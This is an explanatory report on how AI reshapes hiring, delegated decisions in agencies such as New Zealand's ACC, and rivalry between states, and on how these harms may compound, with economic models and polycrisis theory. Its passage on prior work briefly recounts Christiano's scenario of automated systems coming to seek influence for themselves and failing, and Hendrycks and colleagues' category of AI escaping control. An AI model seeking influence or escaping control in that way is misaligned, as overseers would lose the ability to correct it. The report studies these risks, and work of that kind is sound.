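# How AI-driven changes in work, organisational decisions and relations between states compound societal risk

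## The three changes and why they are studied together

Artificial intelligence (AI) is changing who does paid work, how firms and public bodies make decisions, and how states deal with one another. Economists, lawyers and scholars of international relations have mostly studied these changes separately, each with their own evidence and remedies. A smaller literature, mostly written since 2019, treats them as three domains of one system and looks for causal links between them. For example, rivalry between two governments might push a company to make decisions faster, or a loss of staff might leave an agency unable to check its own software.

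### Three domains

One of the more detailed cases of change in work comes from inside the AI industry. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the US company, which develops the Claude models, was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as its use of AI agents grew. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes a goal, works out the steps towards it and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent can run for hours on a single instruction, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees were steering ran for six hours for every hour the employees worked. Those hours measure how long the software ran and are a poor guide to how much useful work it did.

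Juniors fell from 27% of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% by the end of the period studied, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. The company tripled in size within a year, so it was still hiring more technical people in absolute terms, and such fast growth makes it hard to isolate the effect of AI. Anthropic also sells the agents in question. But the pattern also appears in more ordinary businesses. At Catalyst, a London advertising agency, one junior now handles five client accounts that once needed a small team, according to The News International's *AI is quietly wiping out entry-level jobs, experts warn* (2026). AI does the research and writes the first drafts, and the junior deals with the client.

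The second domain, organisational decisions, covers public bodies as well as firms. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) is a public insurer that pays weekly compensation to injured people who cannot work. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) uses internal documents to reconstruct how ACC trained a language model to find claims that staff could suspend quickly. The model reads medical notes, letters from health providers and transcripts of check-in calls. In a trial that began in October 2025, it classed each claim as "suspend", "on track" or "cannot assess". A case manager had 72 hours to review any claim classed as "suspend" and could pass it to a clinical adviser. The first version marked roughly 80% of claims for possible suspension, and staff found those flags to be false positives. The version that ACC settled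 on marked about half. The tool has flagged about 2,100 claims since it went into full use in June 2026.

*ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports ACC's position that humans still make every decision and that the tool is not there to cut costs. Delegation means handing an AI system either a decision or the analysis that in practice settles it. On ACC's account, it has not delegated the decisions, but whether it has delegated the analysis that settles them is harder to judge. Clinical advisers recommended suspension in about 15% of the claims that staff picked for review and 23.5% of those the model picked. A model that is better at finding doubtful claims would produce that rise, but so might the instructions to staff, who were told to ask the adviser "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury". The published figures cannot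 separate the two explanations, and ACC has not released a breakdown of what happened to the claims flagged since June.

In a clearer case from Australia, human assessors collect information about an older person's needs, and a government tool then sets the level of care funding. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that assessors could not override the result, even when someone had asked for reassessment because their health had worsened and the tool placed them on a lower level of support. The health department received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement, but the lower house had yet to vote on it. Both this tool and ACC's take in records and produce a classification. Neither is an agent in the sense above, but organisations can still delegate decisions to them.

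Using a model to rank cases can also help the people ranked. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* describes a model at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that this keeps a further 715 cases a month out of arrears. It is also testing a model to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, to review for error and fraud. Being selected by this model is a burden on the claimant. Researchers quoted in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* found that only 21% of such reviews turn up a payment error, so most of the people reviewed were being paid correctly.

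The third domain is relations between states. A government treats AI as a strategic asset when it tries to have more of it than its rivals do, or to keep some of it from them. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, on national security grounds. Vladimir Putin had already said in 2017 that "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," a remark quoted in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). By February 2019, according to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), governments had announced nearly 20 national AI plans and the US Congress had set up a national security commission on AI. AI chips and models have civilian as well as military uses, so a measure aimed at a rival's army also affects companies and their workers.

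An advertising agency in London, an insurer in New Zealand and an export rule in Washington have no obvious connection beyond the technology. The three changes are studied together to find out whether each makes the others more dangerous or they merely happen at the same time. Governments can deal with them one by one if they only coincide, but if each makes the others worse, a remedy that looks sound within one domain may fail under pressure from outside it. For instance, a government might weaken job protections because a rival state has none, and a rule that a human must check every decision does little once the people who knew how to check have gone.

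### From single failures to interacting ones

Early discussion of AI risk mostly sorted harms by the last step before the damage. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as in a fraud that uses a faked voice. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted both categories but argued that they miss a lot, because the last step is often the end of a long chain of causes. They added structural risk, which is the risk that a technology leads to harm by changing the situation and incentives in which people act, even if nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions.

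The essay's first example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one reading this helped turn a crisis into a general war. The essay acknowledges that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. Its second example is better supported. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cutting the programme. The death was an accident in its final step, but its causes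 were largely structural, so one event can belong to more than one category.

The essay is useful for studying links between domains because it describes causation in both directions. AI can change the environment in which governments and firms compete, and that competition can change how carefully they build and use AI. Together, these effects make a loop possible, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not trace one from start to finish.

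A month later the AI researcher Paul Christiano published a scenario that comes closer to doing so. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) supposed that developers never learn to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. In the first half of the story, firms, police forces and legislatures hand more of their work to systems that excel at goals that are easy to measure, such as raising profit or reducing reported crimes, and human judgement slowly loses influence over where society is going. Some states try to slow this down and fall behind economically and militarily. In the second half, automated systems that have come to seek influence for themselves fail one after another. Christiano thought an unrecoverable failure was most likely during a shock such as a war between states or a serious cyberattack. The story includes all three domains, and rivalry between states is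 part of why nobody repairs the damage at home. The scenario has no data behind it and depends on the opening supposition.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms by who is accountable for them. The first type, diffusion of responsibility, covers harms for which no single creator is primarily responsible. One example is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. *TASRA* also describes a fictional loop in which employers use a prediction algorithm to screen out applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some of those people stay unemployed and turn to theft, the police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and the new arrests make the next prediction worse. The paper cites research only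 for the effect of unemployment on crime, and the other steps are invented. Still, the loop shows how a hiring tool and a policing tool could together do damage that an audit of either one would miss.

Other work of the period discussed interactions between risks more briefly. Hendrycks and colleagues organised their overview around four sources of risk (malicious use, competitive races, organisational failures and AI systems that escape control) and briefly discussed the connections between them near the end. In one of their examples, a corporate race leads to less spending on security, a model leaks, and someone with bad intentions uses it. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 papers and identified 13 categories of society-wide risk. They noted that connections between the categories might amplify the harm, but they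 set out only to describe the papers' claims and did not judge whether those claims were plausible.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, went further and gave harmful feedback loops their own class within structural risk. The other two classes were risks that begin in social conditions, such as a race between companies, and risks that begin in the AI system itself. Kilian admits that it can be hard to say which kind of risk comes first, since each sets off the others. Accounts published in 2025 by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, and by Adam Bales centred on how harms interact.

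### The six links

A link is a causal path by which a change in one domain alters another. Three domains allow six links, because each pair can be linked in either direction. Each direction needs its own evidence, so evidence that AI adoption changes hiring does not show that changes in hiring affect how well an organisation uses AI. A link can ease problems as well as worsen them. Reports from the people involved support some of the six links, but the support for others is so far mainly reasoning.

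1. From organisational decisions to work. A firm or agency gives tasks to AI and then changes whom it hires and what they do. When Anthropic surveyed its managers in April 2026, NDTV reports, roughly one in three of those in machine learning put a drop in their own hiring down to AI, as did one in five of those in software engineering.

2. From work to organisational decisions. An organisation with fewer or less practised staff is less able to check what its systems produce. Nikki Budzinski, a Democratic member of the US Congress, made this point about the Department of Veterans Affairs, which is using AI on a backlog of disability claims after losing 2,700 claims examiners, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Budzinski did not blame AI for the cuts, and the department says a trained employee decides every claim. Skills may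 thin out more quietly as well: some engineers at Anthropic report fewer chances to mentor juniors, who now take their questions to Claude first.

3. From work to relations between states. Lost jobs, or the fear of losing them, can change what voters demand and what a government can raise in tax, and through these its conduct abroad. The path runs through domestic politics, where many other causes are at work, so it is hard to observe.

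4. From relations between states to work. A government that fears falling behind a rival has a reason to speed up automation, or at least to refuse to slow it. This is the mechanism in Christiano's story of the states that brake, and it remains an argument.

5. From organisational decisions to relations between states. When ministries and armies rely on AI for analysis, its speed and its errors enter their dealings with other governments. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a nuclear example. If AI helped one state to track another's missile submarines, the second state might fear for its deterrent and escalate first in a crisis, without any AI-controlled weapon taking part. They left open how plausible this is.

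6. From relations between states to organisational decisions. Competition abroad can push an army, an agency or a company to delegate more and check less. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, expected the United States to take up autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

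## What it means for risks to compound

Harms compound when together they do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benefits agency uses a faulty AI tool that gets 100 claims wrong. Experienced examiners catch 90 of the errors, so the agency issues 10 wrong decisions. If the tool is sound but the agency has lost half its examiners, those who remain make 20 wrong decisions through haste. Adding the two harms gives 30 wrong decisions. But if the agency has both problems at once, the overworked examiners may catch only 40 of the tool's errors. The 60 they miss and the 20 mistakes they make in haste bring the total to 80. The extra 50 are errors by the tool that a full staff would have caught.

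Harms compound when their total damage is greater than the sum of what each would do alone, meaning if it did its damage where it started and left everything else unchanged. If the total equals that sum, the harms simply add up, and if it is smaller, they partly cancel. The sum is hard to measure because nobody can rerun a year without the links between harms. Researchers have to estimate it, for example by comparing agencies that bought the same tool but lost different numbers of staff.

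Compounding differs from coincidence, in which harms happen at the same time but neither affects the other. If a chip company loses sales to an export rule in the same week that an insurer's software wrongly stops payments, the total damage is only the sum of the two.

Correlation from a shared cause is easy to mistake for compounding. A cheaper and better language model might lead a law firm to hire fewer trainees and a ministry to delegate more of its analysis. The two changes would be correlated even if neither affected the other. One way to tell is to look for a case where only one of them changes. If the ministry bans the model and the law firm's hiring doesn't change, that is evidence against a link from the ministry to the firm.

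### Systemic risk in finance and in law

Regulators often describe interacting risks as "systemic", a term from finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) trace its history in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. Kaufman and Scott's much-cited definition contrasts breakdowns in an entire system with breakdowns in its individual parts. After the 2008 financial crisis, Schwarcz described systemic risk as the probability that one event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets.

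Systemic risk in this sense is the chance that a system fails, whereas compounding is about how separate harms add up. Either can occur without the other. A single huge shock could bring down a payment system with no compounding, while in the benefits agency two harms compound and no system is in danger of collapse. Banks also count their losses in money, but a lost job and a misread warning from a rival state have no common unit, which makes T and S harder to compare across the three domains.

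The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, the lead drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would carry the duties for such models.

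Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists a broad range of possible effects, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes. But the legal definition starts from the power of a single model. Hacker and colleagues object that older and smaller models can also do widespread harm, and that decades of finance research traced systemic risk to interactions between components. If a European agency used a tool like the one that sets care funding in Australia, the tool would probably fall outside this definition even if its errors led to many other harms, though other parts of the Act might cover it. The code mentions "compounding effects" only as one of several characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, along with speed and difficulty of reversal.

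The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms and search engines, has no single definition of systemic risk. It lists four groups of systemic risk, including illegal content and threats to elections, and does not limit them to the most advanced technology. Hacker and colleagues think it identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They also want regulators to assess AI models and platforms together, since a recommendation algorithm can spread one model's error to millions of people. Their argument for joint assessment is about compounding, but both laws can also apply to risks that do not compound.

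### Slow stresses, sudden triggers and three pathways

The most developed theory of how crises interact is polycrisis, a word the French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined in the 1990s. According to the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis* programme in Canada, a global polycrisis occurs when crises in several global systems "become causally entangled in ways that cause major human harm". A polycrisis is therefore compounding on a very large scale, but smaller harms can also compound without any crisis.

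The institute's researchers distinguish stresses from triggers. A stress is a slow pressure that builds up in a system and weakens whatever normally keeps it stable. A trigger is a sudden event that pushes the weakened system into crisis. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, stresses built up as banks accumulated opaque securities built on overpriced housing and their balance sheets became more dependent on one another. The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers was the trigger, and it did so much damage because these stresses had already weakened the financial system.

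Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, similarly treat sudden and slow harms as different kinds of risk. A mistake in a power grid run by many AI systems could cause a widespread blackout, while ranking algorithms on social media contribute to a gradual rise in polarisation. In polycrisis theory, slow and sudden harms also affect each other, so the same cloud outage might be a nuisance for an agency with experienced staff and a serious failure for one that stopped recruiting ten years earlier.

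Polycrisis theory describes three main pathways by which trouble in one system involves another: common stresses, domino effects and feedback between systems.

A common stress is a slow pressure that weakens several systems at once. *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions* (Collins, 2026) describes an example involving AI. Canadian banks and insurers increasingly use AI for lending, pricing and claims, and a few American cloud companies own much of the infrastructure behind it. A failure in that infrastructure could hit several parts of one bank, and several banks, on the same day. The data centres also strain electricity grids, and Collins cites a forecast that their worldwide power demand will grow from 82 gigawatts in 2025 to 219 in 2030, mostly because of AI.

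By itself, a common stress only makes losses correlated. If ten banks each lose a day's business to the same outage, the total loss is the sum of the ten. The losses compound if the banks then cause further losses for one another or for their customers, for instance when employers cannot pay wages because their bank cannot process payments.

In a domino effect, a crisis in one system sets off or worsens a crisis in another. In early March 2026, Iranian drone attacks on data centres in the United Arab Emirates disrupted banking, payments and business software in the region. This is an observed case of a conflict between states harming the operations of organisations that had no part in it.

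Collins also describes a longer chain in a scenario. A severe drought cuts the cooling water for data centres while air conditioning strains the grid. Operators reduce their service, and banks' AI systems begin to falter. The public notices how much water the data centres use, and governments restrict that use. Investors then lower their expectations for the industry, share prices fall, and institutions that hold those shares lose money. Every step is plausible, but long chains are less likely than they sound. If each of the five steps after the drought had an 80% chance of following the one before, only about one drought in three would lead to the whole chain.

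Feedback occurs when the effects of a change alter the change itself. In one of Collins's examples, large job losses from AI strengthen populist movements, which then demand limits on AI. If the limits slow the job losses, this is balancing feedback. Even then, Collins counts the loop as a danger for banks, because people who lose their jobs may default on loans and sudden limits could disrupt banks that depend on AI.

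An arms race is a reinforcing feedback because each state's progress in military AI gives its rival a reason to hurry. *Artificial Intelligence in the polycrisis* analyses 14 self-reinforcing dynamics and includes technological arms races among those that AI intensifies. It also finds that AI might counteract some of the trouble, for example through better information gathering and ecological research.

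### A worked example with three domains

A small calculation shows why the strength of the links matters so much. It is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of anything in the world. Suppose that each of the three domains suffers a direct harm of 1, in some common unit. Each domain also passes on a fraction *a* of its total harm to each of the other two. If *x* is the total harm in one domain, then *x* is the direct harm plus what arrives from the two others:

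*x* = 1 + *ax* + *ax*

Solving this gives *x* = 1/(1 − 2*a*). The total for all three domains is therefore 3/(1 − 2*a*).

| Fraction passed to each other domain (*a*) | Total harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 3.75 |
| 0.4 | 15 |
| 0.45 | 30 |
| 0.49 | 150 |
| 0.5 | no finite answer |

When *a* is 0 there are no links, so 3 is the sum S from the definition, and anything above 3 is compounding.

The direct harms, which total 3, are the first round. Each unit of harm affects two other domains, so it causes 2*a* units in the next round. When *a* is 0.1, the rounds are 3, 0.6, 0.12 and so on, and they soon fade. When *a* is 0.4, they are 3, 2.4, 1.92 and so on, and they fade slowly enough to add up to 15. At 0.5, every round is as large as the last, so the total grows without limit. Above 0.5, the rounds get larger, and the formula gives a negative number that has no meaning here.

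The total rises faster and faster as *a* approaches 0.5. Raising *a* from 0.10 to 0.11 adds about 0.1 to the total, while raising it from 0.40 to 0.41 adds about 1.7. The denominator of the fraction, 1 − 2*a*, is the share of the harm that fades from one round to the next. Raising *a* from 0.40 to 0.45 halves that share from 0.2 to 0.1, which doubles the total from 15 to 30. When most of the harm already fades, the same increase makes little difference. So if the true value of *a* is near 0.5, two experts who disagree slightly about the strength of the links could disagree enormously about the danger.

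In this model, all of the compounding comes from the links between domains, which is why the definition compares the total harm with the total in a world where those links are cut. If only one domain, say work, suffers a direct harm of 1, and *a* is still 0.4, the total is 5, with about 2.1 in work itself, because some of the harm comes back, and about 1.4 in each of the others. Three such shocks give 15, exactly three times as much, so it makes no difference whether they arrive together.

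Real systems are less regular than the model. The model has no thresholds, but real shocks that arrive together may overwhelm a safeguard that could have handled them one at a time, as in the benefits agency. It gives every link the same strength, while real links would differ, and some would reduce harm and so be subtracted from the sum. It also lets harm grow without limit, although a society can lose only so much and people change their behaviour long before the harm finishes spreading. "No finite answer" therefore means that nothing inside the model stops the spread, not that the damage would be infinite.

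### Hard cases for the definition

Two harms can have the same cause without compounding. Suppose a new AI model makes voice fraud cheaper and also leads a call centre to dismiss half its staff. If the fraud victims and the former employees are different people with different sources of help, the harms only add up. But if both groups need the same overstretched legal advice service, each makes the other wait longer, and the delay causes further damage. The harms then compound because they are linked through a shared safeguard.

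One harm can also reduce another. The economist Noah Smith described a case on the blog Noahpinion in late 2022. China's economy had slowed sharply, which would normally worry the rest of the world, but lower Chinese demand held down oil prices, which softened the effect on Europe of the war in Ukraine and the sanctions on Russia. On this account, the harms partly cancelled each other. An AI example might be a chip embargo that reduces manufacturers' sales but also slows the automation of jobs in the country it targets. The embargo could still worsen relations between the two states, so judging whether risks compound requires considering all the links between them.

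Some chains are so slow that institutions adapt before the harm arrives. Collins warns that weak entry-level hiring now could leave employers short of mid-career staff in the 2030s, because moving from a first job to a senior one typically takes ten to fifteen years. That gives employers time to train people differently, recruit from elsewhere or find that AI can do the mid-career work too. If they succeed, they avoid the shortage. What they spend on adapting still counts as damage, though it may be much less than the shortage would have caused.

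The three-domain example illustrates the value of having time to respond. If *a* is 0.4 and each round takes five years, the direct harm and two further rounds total 7.3 after ten years, about half of the eventual 15. If institutions then reduce *a* to 0.1, later rounds add only about 0.5, and the total levels off near 7.8. But the delay helps only if somebody uses it, and it is easy to put off dealing with a skills shortage that is ten years away.

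### Is "polycrisis" only a buzzword?

The historian Adam Tooze popularised the word polycrisis in 2022, and it spread widely after the World Economic Forum's Davos meeting in January 2023. Critics soon asked whether it explained anything. In *Polycrisis*, an article for anthropologists, Henig (2023) remarked that at first sight the word looked like more "sleek packaging" for a complicated world. Strategy of Refusal's *The Mirage of Polycrisis* argues from the left that the word spread without real theoretical development, and that Tooze's version offers a mass of data instead of structural explanations. The political scientist Daniel Drezner was a little more sympathetic, granting in *So You're Worried About a Polycrisis* that its proponents were trying to describe something more than "history happening".

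Smith's criticism is more damaging because it concerns the facts as well as the word. On Noahpinion, Smith argued that people readily see connections that are weak or absent, and that an arrow on a diagram does not show that one event strongly affects another. One of Tooze's diagrams had an arrow from China to the boycott of Russian gas, although China had not joined it. Smith also pointed to "buffer mechanisms" that counteract shocks. When supply falls, buyers cut back, so prices rise less than they otherwise would. Central banks raise interest rates to curb inflation, and voters turn against leaders who go too far.

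These buffers are balancing feedbacks, and Smith argues that they often solve problems besides the one that triggered them. The New Deal responded to the Depression, but it also gave the United States a lasting system of social insurance. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Commission proposed raising the EU's 2030 renewable energy target from 40% to 45%, which would help with climate change as well as energy security. Smith called this a "polysolution". James (2024) argues that such crises are nothing new and tend to produce innovations that bring prosperity. Ang (2024), who calls polycrisis a buzzword, proposes the term "polytunity" for the chance to rethink development.

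Defenders of the polycrisis concept have a fair reply to part of this criticism. An article on the website Resilience complained that Drezner used the easing of short-term supply and energy shocks as an argument against planetary limits. Triggers such as these shocks can pass while the underlying stress continues to build. Polycrisis theory also includes balancing feedbacks, and it treats stresses as dangerous because they weaken those feedbacks.

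The definition has changed as well. The version that Smith quoted in 2022 required at least three interacting risks that could cause a "runaway failure" of natural and social systems. The Cascade Institute now requires only entangled crises and major human harm. The newer definition is easier to defend but makes a weaker claim, and someone can accept it without believing that collapse is likely.

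It is fair to call "polycrisis" a buzzword when people use it without showing how one crisis affects another. The criticism applies less to the theory, which makes causal claims that evidence could support or refute. In terms of the worked example, Smith thinks that *a* is usually small and that many of the links have a minus sign, while polycrisis theorists think that the harmful links are stronger and are growing. Nobody has measured the links well enough to show who is right, either for AI or for the crises of 2022. Smith is right that buffers are common and that diagrams of linked crises tend to leave them out. But buffers depend on people and institutions that can still do their work. The examiners in the benefits agency were a buffer, and after the agency lost half its examiners, the rest caught fewer than half as many errors as the full staff had.

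## How firms' decisions change work and demand

When a firm gives a task to AI, it also has to decide what to do about the person who used to do it. It can lay that person off, find them other work, or wait until somebody leaves and not hire a replacement. Not hiring attracts the least attention, but its effects build up. If 7% of the benefits agency's examiners leave each year and the agency replaces none of them, fewer than half remain after ten years, even without dismissals.

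When a firm uses AI in place of workers, it keeps the saved wages, but some of the harm falls on others. Economists call such harm an externality. Two externalities could reach beyond the workers themselves. People without wages spend less, which hurts other firms, and people who never get a first job don't gain the experience that employers will need later.

### A model of lost customers

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why firms would keep replacing workers even if every firm could see that people without wages buy less. Their model has one industry with *N* identical firms. At first, people do all the work, with one worker per task. Each firm then chooses what share of its tasks to automate.

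A task costs the firm a wage *w* if a person does it and *c* if AI does it, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task is harder to integrate. The extra cost of integrating the next task is *k* times the share of tasks the firm has already automated.

Layoffs also cost the industry sales. New jobs or benefits replace a fraction *η* (eta) of the wages that displaced workers lose, and workers spend a fraction *λ* (lambda) of their income on the industry's product. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by

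*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

The firms share those sales equally. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving *s* but loses only *ℓ*/*N* in sales, and its rivals lose the rest.

The firm keeps automating until integrating the next task would cost as much as it gains, which happens when the automated share reaches (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*. If the firms chose together to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The gap between the two shares is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*.

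Suppose *w* = 1, *c* = 0.3, *λ* = 0.5, *η* = 0.3, *k* = 1 and *N* = 5. The saving *s* is 0.7. The lost sales *ℓ* are 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35, of which each firm bears 0.07. Each firm therefore automates 0.7 − 0.07 = 0.63 of its tasks, while the joint optimum is 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. The gap is 0.28, so firms give AI more than a quarter of all tasks even though they would all earn more if people still did them.

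With these numbers, automating 63% raises each firm's profit by 0.022 of a wage for every worker it originally employed. Stopping at 35%, the joint optimum, would have raised it by 0.061. Workers lose more than owners from the extra automation, as their total income falls by 44% instead of about 25%.

A firm can't protect itself by automating less on its own. If one firm stopped at 35% while the other four went to 63%, it would end up 0.017 worse off than if nobody had automated, because it would suffer from their layoffs without getting the full saving. If the other four stopped at 35%, it could raise its gain from 0.061 to 0.100 by going to 63%. Going to 63% is the most profitable choice whatever the others do, so firms would choose it even if they knew about the danger.

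More competition widens the gap between how much firms automate and what would be best for them jointly, contrary to what economists usually expect. A monopolist would have no gap because it would bear the whole loss of sales. With a very large number of firms, each would choose an automation level of almost 0.70, twice the joint optimum. More capable AI also widens the gap. If an automated task yields more output than a human one, each firm has another reason to automate, because it hopes to take customers from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when all firms automate equally.

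Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this an automation arms race, but the comparison is loose. The externality in their basic model doesn't reinforce itself, because a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do, and each automated task removes the same amount of sales however many others are automated.

### Why the model favours a tax on automation

A policy can close the gap in this model only if it changes what a firm gains by automating one more task. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, adds the same amount to sales whatever the firm does. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of every possible profit, so the firm's most profitable choice stays the same. The table shows what several measures would do in the worked example.

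| Measure | Share each firm automates | Joint optimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Basic income, or a tax on profits | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Firms give all their profits to workers | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Retraining doubles the replaced income to 60% | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| A tax of 0.28 on each automated task | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |

Giving profits to workers restores some of the lost sales, but workers spend only half of what they receive on the industry's product. Agreements between firms could do more. If four of the five firms decided together how much to automate, they would automate 42% of their tasks. But each of them would earn more by breaking the agreement, and firms can't easily see how much their rivals have automated.

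The automation tax charges a firm *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.28 here, for the sales that its rivals lose. With the tax, the first automated task brings the firm 0.7 − 0.07 − 0.28 = 0.35 instead of 0.63, so the firm stops automating at the joint optimum.

Firms earn the full joint-optimum profit only if the government returns the tax revenue to them as a lump sum. If the revenue left the industry, each firm would be 0.037 worse off than if nobody had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend it on displaced workers, especially on retraining, which would also reduce the tax needed later. They add that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, so it would need international coordination or a charge at the border. They also think the tax makes more sense as part of a wider design than alone.

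The paper's claim that "only" a tax works is too strong even on its own terms. If displaced workers found new jobs that paid as well as the old ones, *η* would be 1, *ℓ* would be zero and the gap would vanish. If the new jobs paid better, firms would automate too little. The claim therefore depends on the assumption that re-employment is slow or badly paid. Past evidence gives this assumption good support, since economists have found large and lasting earnings losses among people who lose their jobs. But the 30% in the example is only an illustration, and many earlier technologies eventually created better-paid work.

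The assumption that owners spend nothing in the industry is less realistic, but it has less effect on the result. If owners spent half their profits there, firms would automate 0.58 of their tasks instead of 0.63, and the gap would be 0.23. The gap would close only if owners spent all their profits on the industry's product.

The model's most doubtful simplification is that it has only one industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this cautious, because layoffs in one industry also reduce spending in others. But a model of the whole economy would also have to track the money firms save on wages. Owners spend or invest some of it elsewhere, and what firms pay for AI becomes income for people who build chips and data centres. Adding more industries could therefore make the loss larger or smaller. The basic model also keeps output fixed, so firms sell as many goods as before at a lower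 price, and customers who still have an income can buy more with it.

### Employment in 2026

The model's danger arises when automation leaves many people without wages, and national statistics show nothing on that scale so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. It had been 4.4% in February. In *AI and the US labour market*, an analysis for the European Central Bank, Moder and Pommer (2026) also judge that the effect on total employment has been muted so far. But unemployment can be low even when hiring is weak, since the figure leaves out graduates who stay at university because nobody is recruiting.

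The clearest signs of change concern young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from the American company ADP to follow a fixed set of employers, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far a language model could in principle do or speed up their tasks.

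Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had also risen by 10%. With data up to July 2025, this gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap for experienced workers, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%.

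The shortfall comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in these jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them. Employment has fallen most in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves.

Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, rather than AI, for slower employment growth among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, Fortune (2026) reports. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth. Young workers' employment had grown 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth, and the gap barely changed when the researchers allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

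Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. After the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9 points. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, so allowing for education may remove either a false signal or part of the real effect. Some of the difference in trends also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as a description, not an estimate of what AI caused.

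Other American data show a similar pattern. *You’re (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, uses administrative records that match workers to employers. In the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

Economists at the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris examined hiring in more than 1,500 occupations in France. From November 2022 to March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 20.8 percentage points for this age group and 3.8 for people over 50. Permanent hires of young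 software developers and engineers fell by 42%. Hires of all kinds fell by 22.1% in the exposed occupations, so firms did not just switch to temporary contracts.

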